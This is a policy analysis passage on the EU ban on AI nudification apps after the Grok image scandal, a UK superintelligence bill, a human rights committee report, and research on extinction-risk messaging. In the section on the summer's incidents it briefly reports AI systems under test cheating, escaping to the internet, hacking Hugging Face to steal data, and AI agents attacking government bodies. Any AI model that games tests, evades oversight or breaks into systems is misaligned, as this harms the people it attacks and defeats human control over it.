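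Bouchaud (2026) published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed*, on 5 January. Bouchaud works for AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit with core grants from Open Society Foundations, Luminate (which also funds Ada) and the Limelight Foundation. On 7 January Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. On 22 January The New York Times (2026) published its own estimate alongside one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches and campaigns against online abuse.

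| Count by | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images, labelled by Google's Gemini model, with 100 checked by hand | 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by Grok's account on X | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |
| The New York Times | Nine days | A deliberately cautious estimate | At least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised images of women |
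| CCDH | 11 days | 20,000 images from about 4.6 million, labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini | 65%, or about 3 million, showed sexualised images of men, women or children |

The gap between 41% and 65% comes mostly from definitions. The newspaper counted only women and made a conservative estimate, while CCDH counted everyone. With 20,000 images, sampling error is less than one percentage point. CCDH's figure for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH scaled up those 101 images to estimate a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH's staff checked every image of a child by hand.

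None of the counts measured consent. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies, almost never to the person's own post. This suggests that strangers made most of the requests, but the data cover every message to Grok, including ordinary questions.

The figures got less accurate as people repeated them. Bouchaud had collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for images. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief published later that month, described all 50,000 as requests for images. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) credited AI Forensics with what was almost certainly Oh's figure and gave 6,700 as the total for 5 and 6 January, about one twenty-fourth of her count. *EU, apps that "strip" people are under scrutiny* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) described CCDH's 3 million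 "sexualised" images as "sexually explicit".

AI Forensics also checked whether X had fixed the problem. On 9 January X restricted the tool to paying subscribers, and by 13 January fewer than 10% of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal attire. But on 20 January the group's researchers could still get Grok to sexualise pictures of real people. The separate Grok website was producing far more explicit material, which they reported to French regulators.

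### From scandal to ban

The scandal began before anyone had counted the images. On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised pictures of two girls, and French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. The Commission's spokesman called the images "disgusting" on 5 January, the day AI Forensics published, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission “takes very seriously” sexual ‘deepfakes’ of minors*. On 8 January Renew Europe (2026), the liberal group in the Parliament, asked for a debate. A week later, before CCDH had published its count, 57 MEPs from the centre-right to the far left called for a ban under the AI Act, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported.

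The first draft of the Parliament's position on the Omnibus contained no ban on AI nudification apps, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. France and Spain pressed for one in the Council, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the Omnibus without it. The governments added the ban to their position on 10 March, and the main groups in the Parliament agreed to it the next day. The Commission had just told MEPs that the existing AI Act did not prohibit such systems, even those that generate child abuse images, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026).

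The politicians who took credit for the ban talked about victims rather than numbers. The Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* claimed it as the Greens' initiative and cited no count. Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who co-led the Parliament's work with Kokalari, said he had "made sure this issue was brought into" the Omnibus, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The law's preamble mentions the "widespread use" of such systems, but it does not name Grok or give any estimate.

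The best evidence that the scandal was necessary comes from Laura Caroli, who helped write the original Act as an adviser to Brando Benifei during the negotiations. Andrews quotes her in *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* as writing that governments had found bans "almost toxic" and that it would have taken "a massive cross-country scandal" for them even to consider this one. The Act also provides for a yearly review of the list of banned practices, but the Commission missed the first deadline, in August 2025.

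The institutes contributed less. In its January brief, AI Forensics asked the Commission to investigate X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the AI Office to examine whether xAI had kept its promises under the code. It did not ask for a ban. Without either non-profit, journalists would still have had Oh's count and the New York Times estimate. But Bouchaud collected the data on 2 January and published three days later, which is very hard for a group without permanent staff. This fits Birkland's finding that a crisis has more effect when organised groups are ready for it. The early count probably made it harder for X to describe the images as isolated abuse, and news reports kept citing CCDH's larger number until the March votes.

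X had blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualised images, according to Marsh in *Sexualized images on X*. AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but tried to improve its wording. In April 2026, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) proposed that the ban cover only systems without adequate safeguards. It also called for consent to be defined as free, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and for protection for open-source developers who take reasonable care.

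The final law includes all of this, but AlgorithmWatch probably deserves little of the credit. The Parliament had already exempted systems with effective safeguards in March, and the definition of consent comes mostly from EU data protection law. Legislators did not adopt the organisation's more unusual demand that any app editing pictures of real people should have to ask for those people's consent, with exceptions for art and satire. The law requires a way of collecting consent only for systems intended to make intimate images.

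### What the ban covers

The new clauses in Article 5 took effect on 2 December 2026. A company may not sell a system designed to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It may also not sell a general system if users can predictably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Users break the law only if they make the images on purpose. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for work such as police investigations. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

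Most of the pictures that researchers counted in January would be legal under this ban. To count as intimate, an image must show genitals, exposed buttocks or breasts, or sexual activity, and the preamble excludes partial nudity that reveals none of these. The ban therefore does not protect a woman whom a stranger has edited into an ordinary bikini, although requests like this started the scandal. AI Forensics warned in January that narrow definitions would miss such pictures, as well as those in which a Muslim woman's hijab is removed. The ban does cover the more explicit images that AI Forensics found on Grok's website.

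### Why one harm moved faster

Grok posted its pictures in public, often under the victim's own photograph, so researchers could count them within days. A woman marked down by a hiring program usually gets a standard rejection and may never learn that software was involved. Proving bias requires the scores of many applicants, which the employer or the software company holds. The high-risk duties would have made companies test for bias and keep records, so the delay also postpones evidence that might cause a scandal about hiring.

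The ban also cost European businesses less than the high-risk duties would. AlgorithmWatch noted that most large general-purpose systems already tried to block such images, and no government wanted to defend nudification apps. The high-risk duties fall on banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe, and Germany's chancellor spoke up for the manufacturers.

Legislators applied the argument about missing standards unevenly. From December companies have had to judge whether their safeguards against intimate images are "reasonable and adequate", a phrase that no technical standard explains. The high-risk rules are much longer and cover far more products, so they need more guidance. Still, lawmakers seem willing to accept uncertainty when they are angry enough about the harm.

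The ban also depended on the bill that rights groups opposed. The Omnibus was already before the Parliament and the Council when the scandal broke, so MEPs could amend it instead of waiting for the Commission to propose a new law. Governments that wanted the ban could also threaten to hold up the postponement of duties that other governments urgently needed. In Britain, supporters of the Ryder Review never had such a bill.

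### The institutes focused on catastrophic risk

These institutes had less at stake in the Omnibus. It kept the original timetable for the duties on the most capable models and gave the AI Office wider powers over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. FLI had campaigned against deepfakes, but in its newsletter on the failed trilogue it summarised the press coverage and took no side on the delay.

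Much of the same issue covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and that Anthropic had decided not to release. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain argued that Britain had tested the model within six days but depended on the company's goodwill, while the EU had legal powers but needed more of Britain's technical skill. The Parliament's internal market committee, which was also handling the Omnibus, invited Anthropic to a hearing about the model.

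## Britain in autumn 2026: a superintelligence bill and a human rights report

Farrell's point about the Claude Mythos test applies to British AI policy in general. The AI Security Institute can test a new model quickly, but only if the company agrees, because Parliament has never given it legal powers. In one week of September 2026, two groups of politicians asked the government to change this. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers that Sobel chairs, called for a general AI law and a new regulator.

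Sobel's bill was the work of ControlAI, a campaign group that has spent two years briefing politicians one at a time. The committee collected evidence in the traditional way, from institutes, rights groups, companies and regulators, for more than a year.

### The law Labour had promised

Both calls arose from the same grievance. In the King's Speech of July 2024, Labour had said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for AI, answered a parliamentary question about progress by saying that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, opened a short Lords debate by asking how ministers assessed the case for a bill covering every sector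 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

By July, ministers were instead offering a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government mentioned it, along with the work of the AI Security Institute, in answer to another question in the Lords. A bill to help companies grow has a very different aim from one that restricts a few of them.

The one relevant law that Labour did pass, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, loosened the rules on decisions made by machines alone. Previously, an organisation could let a machine alone make a decision with serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan, only if a contract required it, another law authorised it or the person explicitly agreed. The Act allows such decisions on most other legal grounds too. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them challenge it or ask for a human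 to review it, and stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, opposed the change while the bill was before Parliament. They failed to stop it, although Labour had a large majority and its manifesto had promised more AI regulation.

Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. He promoted Narayan to minister of state for AI and let him attend Cabinet.

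### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. It is a campaign group rather than a research institute, because its policy papers aim to win support for one demand. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) also calls it a campaign group.

ControlAI's staff meet legislators, explain the danger and invite them to sign a public statement. One of them, Leticia García Martínez, wrote in 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 politicians between late 2024 and May of that year. About a third were MPs, a third were peers and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI also commissions polls. In a YouGov poll from January 2025, 60% of British adults favoured banning AI that is smarter than humans, and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before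 releasing them.

Time reported 16 supporters of the statement in February 2025, and The Guardian reported more than 100 that December. Sobel put the number at over 125 in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, his PoliticsHome article from the summer of 2026. That is less than a tenth of all MPs and peers. A backbencher gives up nothing by signing, and Labour had already promised what the signatories ask for, "binding regulations" on the most powerful AI. Still, ControlAI was meeting a need, because most MPs have a handful of staff and no adviser on AI, and few other organisations were offering to explain extinction risk in person.

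The demands reached Parliament well before the bill did. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax urged ministers to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These are almost the same as ControlAI's aims. A month earlier, Sobel had argued for regulation in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, published on a Labour website (Sobel, 2025).

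By June Sobel had also proposed an amendment, which campaigners call the "kill switch", to a cyber security bill. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* sets out the text, which would let ministers use emergency powers over a data centre or an AI model if they had reasonable grounds to think that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach of important networks. ControlAI keeps a copy on its website. Sobel has since encouraged the Lords to take up the idea.

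### What the bill would ban

An older ControlAI policy brief used "superintelligence" in its usual sense of AI far beyond human ability, and proposed that no system should surpass human intelligence in general tasks. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* instead defines it as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

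This definition is more practical than the old one because a court could hear evidence about whether a system could defeat the police, whereas there is no agreed way to measure general intelligence. It is also wider in one respect, since a program that could only disable police communications might qualify.

The draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor", because a court can't wait until a system has defeated the police. The first is computing power. Data centres that the home secretary designates would have to keep a register of their customers and report suspicious use. The second covers four skills that a system can exercise without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The third is automated AI research, in which AI systems choose and run experiments without a person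 approving each stage.

Under section 7, work designed to improve one of the four skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A London laboratory could therefore commit an offence by training a model to break into computer networks on its own, even if the aim was to help customers find their weak points before criminals do. The people responsible could go to prison for life. The company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the court would normally order the model to be destroyed. Automated research carries the same penalties.

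Most news coverage described a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built. The draft would also stop work that AI companies are doing now, and Google DeepMind does much of its work in London. This wider scope is easier to justify if companies could build superintelligence within a few years, because a ban on superintelligence alone would then come too late. If they are decades away, the draft would criminalise a good deal of ordinary security research for very little benefit.

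The bill would give the home secretary strong enforcement powers. Inspectors could test a company's system without letting the company watch. In an emergency, the home secretary could order a company to stop work for up to six months, even if it had broken no rules. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban, hold a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year, and rehearse its plans in case somebody builds a superintelligence.

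The draft has some slips that government lawyers would have caught. For example, the penalty for ignoring the home secretary's safety precautions refers to section 13(7), which only requires the home secretary to review an assessment, when the offence is two subsections later.

Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In his article, Sobel also quoted Geoffrey Irving, who had recently left as chief scientist of the AI Security Institute and thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet.

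One objection, which peers had already debated in January, is that a British ban would not bind American or Chinese laboratories. According to Westminster Brief, one peer told the Lords that research can happen "in effect, anywhere", so the rules would have to be global. Baroness Harding replied by citing the Warnock committee, whose proposal that scientists should not grow human embryos for more than 14 days became British law and then a model for other countries. Westminster Brief also records a debate three days later in which another peer developed the comparison and cited treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

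The embryo example is encouraging but not a very close parallel, because no government thought a 14-day limit on embryo research would make it lose a war or a large share of the world economy. Sobel accepts that his bill may not produce a treaty on its own, but he says it would force the government to confront the problem.

### The committee's inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has 12 members, half of them Labour. In July 2025 it began an inquiry into whether existing law protects people's rights when organisations use AI. The committee received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions, according to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham.

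Witnesses came from both groups of institutes that have competed over AI policy, though not in equal numbers. They included at least five rights or campaign groups, one research institute focused on near-term harm and one laboratory focused on keeping AI under control. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) shows Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute sharing a panel with an academic and a broadcaster in October 2025. The second panel that day consisted of Glitch, which campaigns against online abuse, Amnesty International UK, Privacy International and Big Brother Watch. JUSTICE appeared in December, along with a barrister and the Law Society. On the catastrophic risk side, the inquiry's page lists Iulian Serban of LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit.

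Companies and regulators also gave evidence. In the last session, in February 2026, members questioned Narayan, and executives from Meta and Microsoft said they would welcome more consistent global rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Existential risk was one of several subjects members raised, after misinformation and child safety.

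The committee concluded that British law could not cope with AI. It had heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disadvantage ethnic minorities more, and about systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason. Victims often don't know that a machine was involved, so they can't complain. Most of the relevant law applies when somebody uses a system, which lets large developers pass the blame to smaller customers who can't see how the system works.

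Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations. The committee wants a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, with light duties for something like a shopping assistant and approval before release for systems that could seriously damage people's rights. Developers would have to look for such harm and reduce it. People would have a right to know when organisations used AI to make important decisions about them. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice and punish offenders.

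The oddest recommendation is the one on prohibited uses. It would ban manipulation below the level of awareness, software that guesses emotions, and misuse of profiling or biometric data. It would also make it illegal to develop very powerful systems, "such as Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence", where they risked widespread and very serious harm, including through a "capacity to evade effective human control". The human rights committee had spent most of its time on prisons, police and employers, but here it recommended much the same ban as ControlAI.

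The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), gives examples of what Parliament might ban, but superintelligence is not among them. The report's summary refers only to "the most dangerous uses of AI".

| | Sobel's bill | The committee's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Author | ControlAI | MPs and peers, with an academic adviser |
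| Main concern | Loss of control and national security | Discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy |
| Who has duties | AI developers and large data centres | Developers, suppliers and users of AI |
| Banned | Superintelligence, work on four skills and automated AI research | Manipulative and intrusive uses, and very powerful systems that risk widespread harm |
| Enforcer | The home secretary, or a body the home secretary chooses | A new independent regulator |
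| Access to models | Inspectors can demand it | Approval before release for high-risk systems |
| Abroad | A duty to seek a global ban | Full effect for the Council of Europe's AI convention |

Both laws would cover access to models, and under either one the AI Security Institute would no longer depend on companies' consent for that access.

### Whose ideas the committee took

Birtwistle told the committee that AI is regulated in Britain "only incidentally and not well", and that many of its most important uses, including recruitment and much of the public sector, had no regulator, according to Computer Weekly. The committee similarly found a "patchy and confused" legal landscape with gaps that leave people without redress. Ada had been saying this since its 2023 report on the white paper, which helps explain the close similarity, but several witnesses from rights groups held the same view.

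The committee asked for a new body, going further than the Ada Lovelace Institute, which in 2023 had wanted to strengthen the existing regulators. Some members had come to this view on their own. Computer Weekly reported that in February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI to the drug industry and said nobody would dream of doing without a medicines regulator. Regulators at the same meeting had just explained that they could neither approve nor refuse a new AI product, and this probably did as much to build support for a new body as any institute's submission.

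Ada and AI Now argued in 2023 that developers should not be able to push their duties on to customers, and the EU's AI Act adopted much of that principle. The committee says the Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for its own proposal on developers' duties. Most of the committee's list of banned uses also resembles Article 5 of the Act. Where an institute's proposal and a clause of the Act are this similar, the Act is the more likely source of the committee's recommendation, because a parliamentary committee finds it easier to recommend something that 27 countries have already passed.

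The committee wants stronger protection for people subject to automated decisions than the 2025 Act gives, and it warns that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make a decision human. On this issue it sided with the groups that had lost the argument a year earlier. It also wants the new law to implement the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain has signed but not ratified. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had pressed for quick ratification in its submission, which its *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025) summarises.

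The ban on superintelligence has no equivalent in the EU Act, and it was not a standard demand of the rights groups. It most likely entered the report through Sobel, because he attended the hearings in October and December 2025 and was campaigning on the subject by then. But he did not fully control the text. Lord Alton, an independent peer, chaired those hearings, the session with Narayan and the meeting on 9 September where ten members agreed the report. LawZero's evidence could have persuaded some of them, and others may have thought the ban too hypothetical to be worth opposing. ControlAI can fairly claim some of the credit, though its influence was probably indirect.

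The near-term groups also worked outside the committee. On 3 September the Open Rights Group had published a report on AI in public services, with forewords by a Labour, a Liberal Democrat and a Green MP. *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* puts the state's AI contracts at about 1,500, worth £3.35 billion. The group asked Narayan to regulate these systems in line with human rights. The report received much less attention than a letter about superintelligence did the following week.

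### What ministers said

The government rejected Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that officials were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The government did not change its position after the letter of 11 September, which asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

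Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November, when the Commons would deal with backbenchers' bills in order of priority. Bills introduced under this rule are so far down the list that MPs seldom reach them, and without government support they almost never become law. The bill's supporters knew this and wanted publicity and a text that ministers could borrow from.

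At the Labour conference, Narayan gave another reason for refusing a bill. He said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the data centres and energy to build one and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He added that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

When Breese (2026) asked lawyers about this for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought Narayan was overstating the legal position. A company that trains a model on unlicensed books risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the law doesn't forbid the training, and the company could pay for licences. The nearest British test case settled little, because Getty Images dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence Stability AI had trained its model in Britain.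 The argument about data centres is weaker still. The government wants more of them, so the protection that comes from having few would shrink as more were built.

Narayan's remark was also bad news for the committee, whose first request was a bill. The government had two months, until 14 November, to respond to the report.

Burnham set out his position on 30 November, in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, and called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reported in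 December that he wanted international principles before any British AI bill.

The speech gave ControlAI its venue and a prime minister who talked about loss of control much as Sunak had, but it did not include the ban. The committee had also called for independent checks and disclosure, but it wanted them in British law, whereas the Compact depends on governments that have not yet agreed to it. The United States refused to sign a much vaguer declaration in Paris in 2025.

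### The summer's incidents

Sobel began his article with an event at OpenAI, which had admitted that AI systems under test had looked for ways to cheat, escaped to the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the information they needed. Reports followed of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that AI companies had failed to "act responsibly" and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Financial regulators issued warnings about the most capable models. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links Sobel's bill and a similar American one to growing fears of AI escaping human control.

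These events explain the attention the bill received much better than they explain its existence. A copy of ControlAI's draft seems to have been online by May, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Sobel's kill-switch amendment dates from the start of June at the latest, and Lord Fairfax had made the same demands in January. ControlAI had more than 100 supporters by December 2025 and about 25 more by the following summer, so its briefings had recruited most of them before any agent escaped. MPs had been discussing AI and hacking since at least December 2025, when a speaker in a Commons debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025) described a cyber-attack that Anthropic said AI had carried out almost alone.

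The reports about American and Canadian government websites came out on 25 September and 1 October, too late to have influenced the bill or the letter, but they could have influenced Burnham. In July the government had answered a question about AI legislation by talking about growth, and by the end of November the prime minister was warning about self-improving machines. Between those dates, incidents occurred through the summer and autumn, Burnham took office wanting an issue of his own, and Britain's G20 presidency drew closer. Any two of these would probably have produced a speech on AI safety. ControlAI's briefings may have made Labour MPs readier to welcome it, and the letter's request about the G20 arrived shortly before Burnham told his party conference that he would put AI "centre stage" there. But Britain was going to chair the G20 anyway, and Burnham would have known he could use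 it to promote his theme without hearing so from ControlAI.

ControlAI's part fits Kingdon's scheme fairly well, because the group had a written proposal and a list of friendly politicians ready when the problem became news, as GovAI and CLTR had in 2023. But GovAI and CLTR offered officials a method for testing models, which Sunak could adopt without passing a law or annoying the companies. ControlAI proposed a criminal ban, and ministers could agree with almost everything it said about the danger and still reject the ban.

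ControlAI also borrowed from the institutes. Its list of forbidden skills includes hacking, manipulation and weapons, which also appear in the EU's code of practice and in the frameworks of the large AI companies. GovAI's staff and their co-authors had helped to establish these as the skills to test for, whereas ControlAI says nobody should be allowed to improve them.

The incidents influenced the committee's report much less. Members had finished taking evidence before most of the incidents happened, and they wrote that high-profile developments since then illustrated the importance of the issues. The hacking of an AI company gave ministers a reason to talk about control, but not to act on prisoner profiling or automated dismissals, which happen out of public view.

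## What surveys and consultation data show about influence

Ministers who talk about loss of control while automated dismissals go unregulated are open to the complaint that fear of extinction crowds out the harms AI is already doing. *Nature* made this complaint in 2023, and *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords committee on large language models thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated. If the complaint is justified, institutes that study catastrophe gain influence at the expense of those that study current harms.

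### The crowding-out argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, pieced the argument together from interviews, opinion articles and blog posts. It starts from the claim that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation.
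- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second claim in the argument is that anything with these effects distracts people from the harms of today's AI. If both claims are true, talk of extinction is a distraction.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of this is unsupported. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is enough to explain that. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, but they usually played the risks down. Warning of extinction to avoid regulation would be an odd gamble for a company, because frightened politicians might regulate it sooner. Swoboda and colleagues also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic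 risk. They deny that attention is always a fixed quantity, though they accept some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data may help with present harms but do nothing about extinction.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and lobbied on the AI Act, so he has an interest in the answer. The reply is good on investment, because the critics have not shown that extinction talk raised any money, but it is weaker on Britain. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, but say this is normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. That doesn't explain why Sunak chose this subject for a summit, which was what the unions and campaigners were complaining about.

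The crowding-out argument is stronger when it is limited to officials' time, because officials preparing a summit on weapons and loss of control can't spend the same weeks on discrimination by hiring software. But this only counts as crowding out if they would otherwise have worked on discrimination. This was doubtful in 2023, because ministers had already put off new laws and had originally intended the taskforce to promote AI. The turn to safety probably displaced industrial policy more than work on discrimination.

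### Experiments on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public recruited through the survey company Prolific. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

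Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing a problem, how likely the problem was within ten years, and how serious it would be. The table shows the difference, in points on the rating scale, between people who had read about catastrophe and the control group. Bold figures remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some will look true by chance.

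| Rating | February, 3,000 Americans | May, 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans | June, 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about catastrophe made people about a quarter of a point more worried about it, a small effect. When the June participants answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after correction. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose. In the June experiment, where participants rated all the risks, every group thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophes.

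The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May. Its p-value after the correction was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is the closest the data come to showing crowding out. It also came from the only experiment with British participants. The larger American experiment in June found no fall, and its margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. The May result may be a fluke, or British readers may have reacted differently, and the article doesn't report the British results separately. Anyone who wants to apply the findings to Britain should repeat the experiment there.

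The questions also limit what the experiments can show. When people rate risks, they can report more worry about all of them at once. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the earlier experiments, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also weaker exposure than people had in the spring of 2023, when the same warnings were in the news for months.

### Why the public's worries don't settle the matter

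The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. It sensibly concludes that the experiments count against the simple theory that individuals are distracted from these harms, but do not show what happens to official agendas, research money and regulators' attention.

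A reader can worry about several AI risks at once, but a minister has only so many hours, specialist officials and places for bills in the parliamentary timetable. Two people who both rate extinction and biased hiring at eight out of ten can still disagree about which bill should come first. An experiment on ministers would therefore have to make them choose between risks rather than rate each one separately.

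Ministers also don't seem to take their AI priorities from the public. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports a poll of 1,928 British adults in late 2025, in which 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Almost three-quarters wanted to restrict or ban some uses on ethical or social grounds despite economic benefits. Labour had still not introduced its promised AI bill.

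Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied why public opinion about AI has so little political force. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded both their stated views and whether they signed real petitions on Change.org. People knew little about AI and automation, were pessimistic about jobs and wanted the government to act, but AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in any of the three countries. Politicians can safely ignore a demand if few voters will punish them for it. This leaves room for advisers, companies and institutes to influence policy, so some AI risks could crowd out others inside a government department even if public opinion did not change.

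### Which warnings move people

Some organisations worried about extinction have concluded that they should talk about other risks instead. Researchers at the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Having to choose stopped them from scoring every message equally, which a rating scale allows.

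Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The mental health result depended heavily on one badly received message about an AI therapist. When a theme has only three messages, the wording of one can strongly affect the theme's result.

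Choosing a message is also very different from acting on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues want a movement that will also support rules against catastrophic risk, and they hope everyday worries will create demand for it. This reverses the crowding-out complaint, because people who fear extinction are taking up the near-term institutes' subjects to attract public support that their own subject doesn't.

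In March 2026, Social Change Lab reported a British trial of 3,467 adults that measured behaviour more directly. The lab had sought funding for experiments in Britain and the United States in its proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. On the lab's index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Messages about job losses did much worse than in the American test by Trippenbach and colleagues, perhaps because that test had no environmental messages to compete with them.

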